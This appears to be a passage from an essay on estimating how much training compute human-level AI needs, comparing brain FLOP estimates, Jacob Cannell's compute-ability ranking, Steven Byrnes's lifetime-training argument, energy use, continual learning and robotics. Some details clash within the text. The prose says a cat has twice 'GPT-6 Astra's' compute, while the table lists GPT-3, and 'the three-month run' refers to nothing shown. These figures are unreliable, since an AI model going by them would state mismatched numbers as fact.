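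If 1e27 is enough for mathematical research, such a proof is likely, say 80%. If mathematical research takes 1e30, the proof is very unlikely, say 1%. The proof therefore multiplies the odds that 1e27 is enough by 80. Prior odds of 7 to 3 become 560 to 3, a probability of 99.5%, and prior odds of 1 to 9 become 80 to 9, a probability of about 90%.

The proof would be weaker evidence if the job were running a biology laboratory, with the same starting probabilities. The proof is still 80% likely if 1e27 is enough for laboratory work. But it might be 40% likely even if laboratory work takes 1e30, because mathematics could be easier for machines. The proof would then only double the odds that 1e27 is enough.

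| Probability that 1e27 FLOP is enough | Brain estimate of 1e15 | Brain estimate of 1e21 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either job, before the proof | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| Mathematical research, after the proof | 99.5% | 90% | 10 points |
| Running a laboratory, after the proof | 82% | 18% | 64 points |

The probabilities are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. Revising the brain estimate barely changes the forecast for a job that AI has visibly started to do. It changes the forecast for a distant job as much as before, because AI's success at the first job is little evidence about the distant one. Most disagreement about the compensation argument is about which row a given ability belongs in. OpenAI's results for research tasks are a reason for caution, since two kinds of work at the same company had success rates of 79% and 25%.

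### Ranking brains and networks together

Jacob Cannell proposed in 2022 that a single quantity explains most differences in ability among brains and artificial networks. It is the compute per step multiplied by the number of steps in training or in a lifetime. The rule applies only to the best systems of their kind, with flexible designs, efficient learning methods and enough data. The table below includes some of the 17 examples Cannell ranked. Its last column shows what the figures for brains would be if a brain estimate a million times higher applied to every animal.

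| System | Total FLOP | With brains a million times higher |
|---|---|---|
| The worm *C. elegans* | 1e11 | 1e17 |
| Honey bee | 1e17 | 1e23 |
| AlexNet, an early deep image classifier | 5e17 | 5e17 |
| Visual cortex of an owl monkey | 1e21 | 1e27 |
| CLIP, a later vision model | 1e21 | 1e21 |
| Cat | 2e21 | 2e27 |
| Raven | 2e22 | 2e28 |
| VPT, which plays Minecraft | 5e22 | 5e22 |
| GPT-3 | 3e23 | 3e23 |
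| Human language areas | 1e24 | 1e30 |
| Whole human brain | 1e25 | 1e31 |

In the original figures, networks have compute close to that of the brain regions that do similar work. Cannell judges CLIP to be somewhat better than the monkey's visual cortex, and language models to have mastered syntax and much of meaning. In the last column, which uses the higher brain estimate, compute no longer matches ability. A worm has a fifth of AlexNet's compute, and a cat has twice that of GPT-6 Astra. If the higher estimate is right, compute doesn't predict ability across brains and networks, so anyone who thinks it does has a reason to reject that estimate.

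Cannell extrapolated the growth of training compute to predict AI about as capable as a person between 2026 and 2032, with a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. Cannell also argues that the rule fits the history of machine vision better than Cotra's method, because adding long training horizons would have made monkey-level vision look far out of reach.

Cannell ranked VPT somewhere between a cat and a raven, but critics doubted this. One put it well below a cat, because it might only have memorised common human strategies in a game much simpler than the real world. Another pointed out that a patient trainer can teach a cat to recognise commands. Cannell withdrew a claim that VPT played as well as expert humans, but maintained that a cat could not learn the long sequence of steps needed to craft a diamond tool. Animals and networks share so few tasks that their ranking depends a good deal on who is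 judging.

GPT-4 is harder to reconcile with the rule. Its training took an estimated 2e25 FLOP, twice Cannell's figure for a human brain, yet it could not do most human jobs. This doesn't refute the rule, because Cannell expects software to catch up some time after hardware reaches the brain's level. But the rule doesn't specify how long that will take, and because it counts only efficient systems, its defenders can dismiss any disappointing system as inefficient. The rule would therefore be a poor basis for predicting a date, though it is decent evidence that the ratio of the compute AI needs to the compute the brain uses is closer to one than to a millionth.

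### What counts as training a brain

Whether a brain's training includes evolution makes an enormous difference to the comparison. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that evolution shouldn't count. He compares the genome to the code that programmers write, and a person's lifetime of learning to training. On this view, a forecaster should multiply Carlsmith's range of FLOP/s estimates by about a billion seconds, which gives 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP.

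The size of the genome supports Byrnes's argument. Olin-Ammentorp's lowest estimate of the information in the brain's synapses is nearly 80,000 times what the genome holds, so most of what a person knows, such as Mandarin or chemistry, can't be written in the genome.

A short program can still be very hard to find, though, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find the one in the genome. AI researchers look for theirs partly by thinking and partly by running experiments, and the lifetime total leaves out the compute those experiments use. Cotra gave such reasons, among others, for multiplying her own lifetime figure by 1,000, which brought it to 1e27 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra used about that much and still falls short of a person in some ways. Byrnes could reply that today's code is much worse than the genome's. If so, forecasters can use the lifetime total to estimate how much compute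 training will take after somebody finds better code, but not to predict when that will happen.

Byrnes's comparison is also unusually sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing power. If the brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, anyone who found code as good as the genome's could train a humanlike AI with a thousandth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute. If it runs at 2e21 FLOP/s, they would need 2,000 times GPT-6 Astra's training compute, unless their code was also far more efficient than the brain.

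Byrnes gives less weight to the brain's energy efficiency. A machine that used 10,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 200 kilowatts. At 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs $14 an hour, which Byrnes notes is below the local minimum wage. Another participant in the discussion thought the brain's efficiency might be a clue that it relies on clever circuits that artificial networks lack. Bats, for example, can detect time differences of 10 nanoseconds with neurons that fire about 100 times a second. This is a reason to expect that AI is missing ideas that more compute might not supply.

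### Abilities that machines have yet to match

People learn from far less text than language models do. Nesov's guesses for the Opus 4 series include about 60 training tokens for each active parameter, which comes to 1.35e13 words. Someone who listened to speech for 16 hours a day would hear about 2.2e9 words in 32 years, so by Nesov's guess the model trained on roughly 6,000 times as many. Cannell disputes that this makes machines wasteful, because people also learn from their eyes and other senses. Counting those senses, a brain receives about 1e16 bits in a lifetime, a thousand times as many as some language models train on. Sight may explain how a child learns what a cup is, but it explains less well how a student learns law from a few hundred books.

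Training a large AI model also takes far more energy than a human uses while growing up. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that a human body uses as much energy in 25 years as it takes to train a model with 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At 100 watts, that is about 22 megawatt-hours. The three-month run at 300 megawatts would use 30,000 times as much. A trained model can serve millions of users, so the training energy per user can be small, but a system that must keep learning would use some of that energy repeatedly.

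The second gap is continual learning. A person can use a new fact immediately and build on it for years. Developers train a language model in one phase and run it in another. While running, the model can use new information in its input, but this doesn't change its parameters. The brain appears to efficiently update only the parts relevant to what it learns, but Olin-Ammentorp finds no method that does the same for a large model.

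Physical work poses both problems and also requires speed. A robot in an unfamiliar building has to react to events as they happen and adjust to conditions missing from its training, all with limited power and communications. Olin-Ammentorp's review, revised in February 2026, describes natural environments as still challenging for AI.

No existing AI system has these abilities, so none can fix the product of the brain estimate and the compute AI needs relative to the brain. A higher brain estimate can therefore still raise the requirement, and biology gives some reason to think it might. The case for a low brain estimate was weakest for learning, since some proposed learning rules keep changing a synapse between spikes. If learning quickly from few examples depends on compute-intensive processes at every synapse, today's models may need little compute to run partly because they leave those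 processes out.

Batching would be harder with a model that kept changing its parameters for each user. It works because many users share the same parameters. Such a model would need a separate copy, or at least a separate set of changes, for each user, so fewer users could share the work of loading parameters.

The difference between the brain estimates would be clearest in a robot that needed as much compute as a brain. An H100 performs about 2e15 FLOP/s at low precision, so the robot could run on one processor if the brain estimate is 1e15 FLOP/s, but would need a million processors and about 1.5 gigawatts if it is 2e21. Engineers may well find a way to fold laundry that takes less compute than the brain uses, as they did for conversation, but that remains a guess until a robot learns new physical jobs about as readily as a person does.
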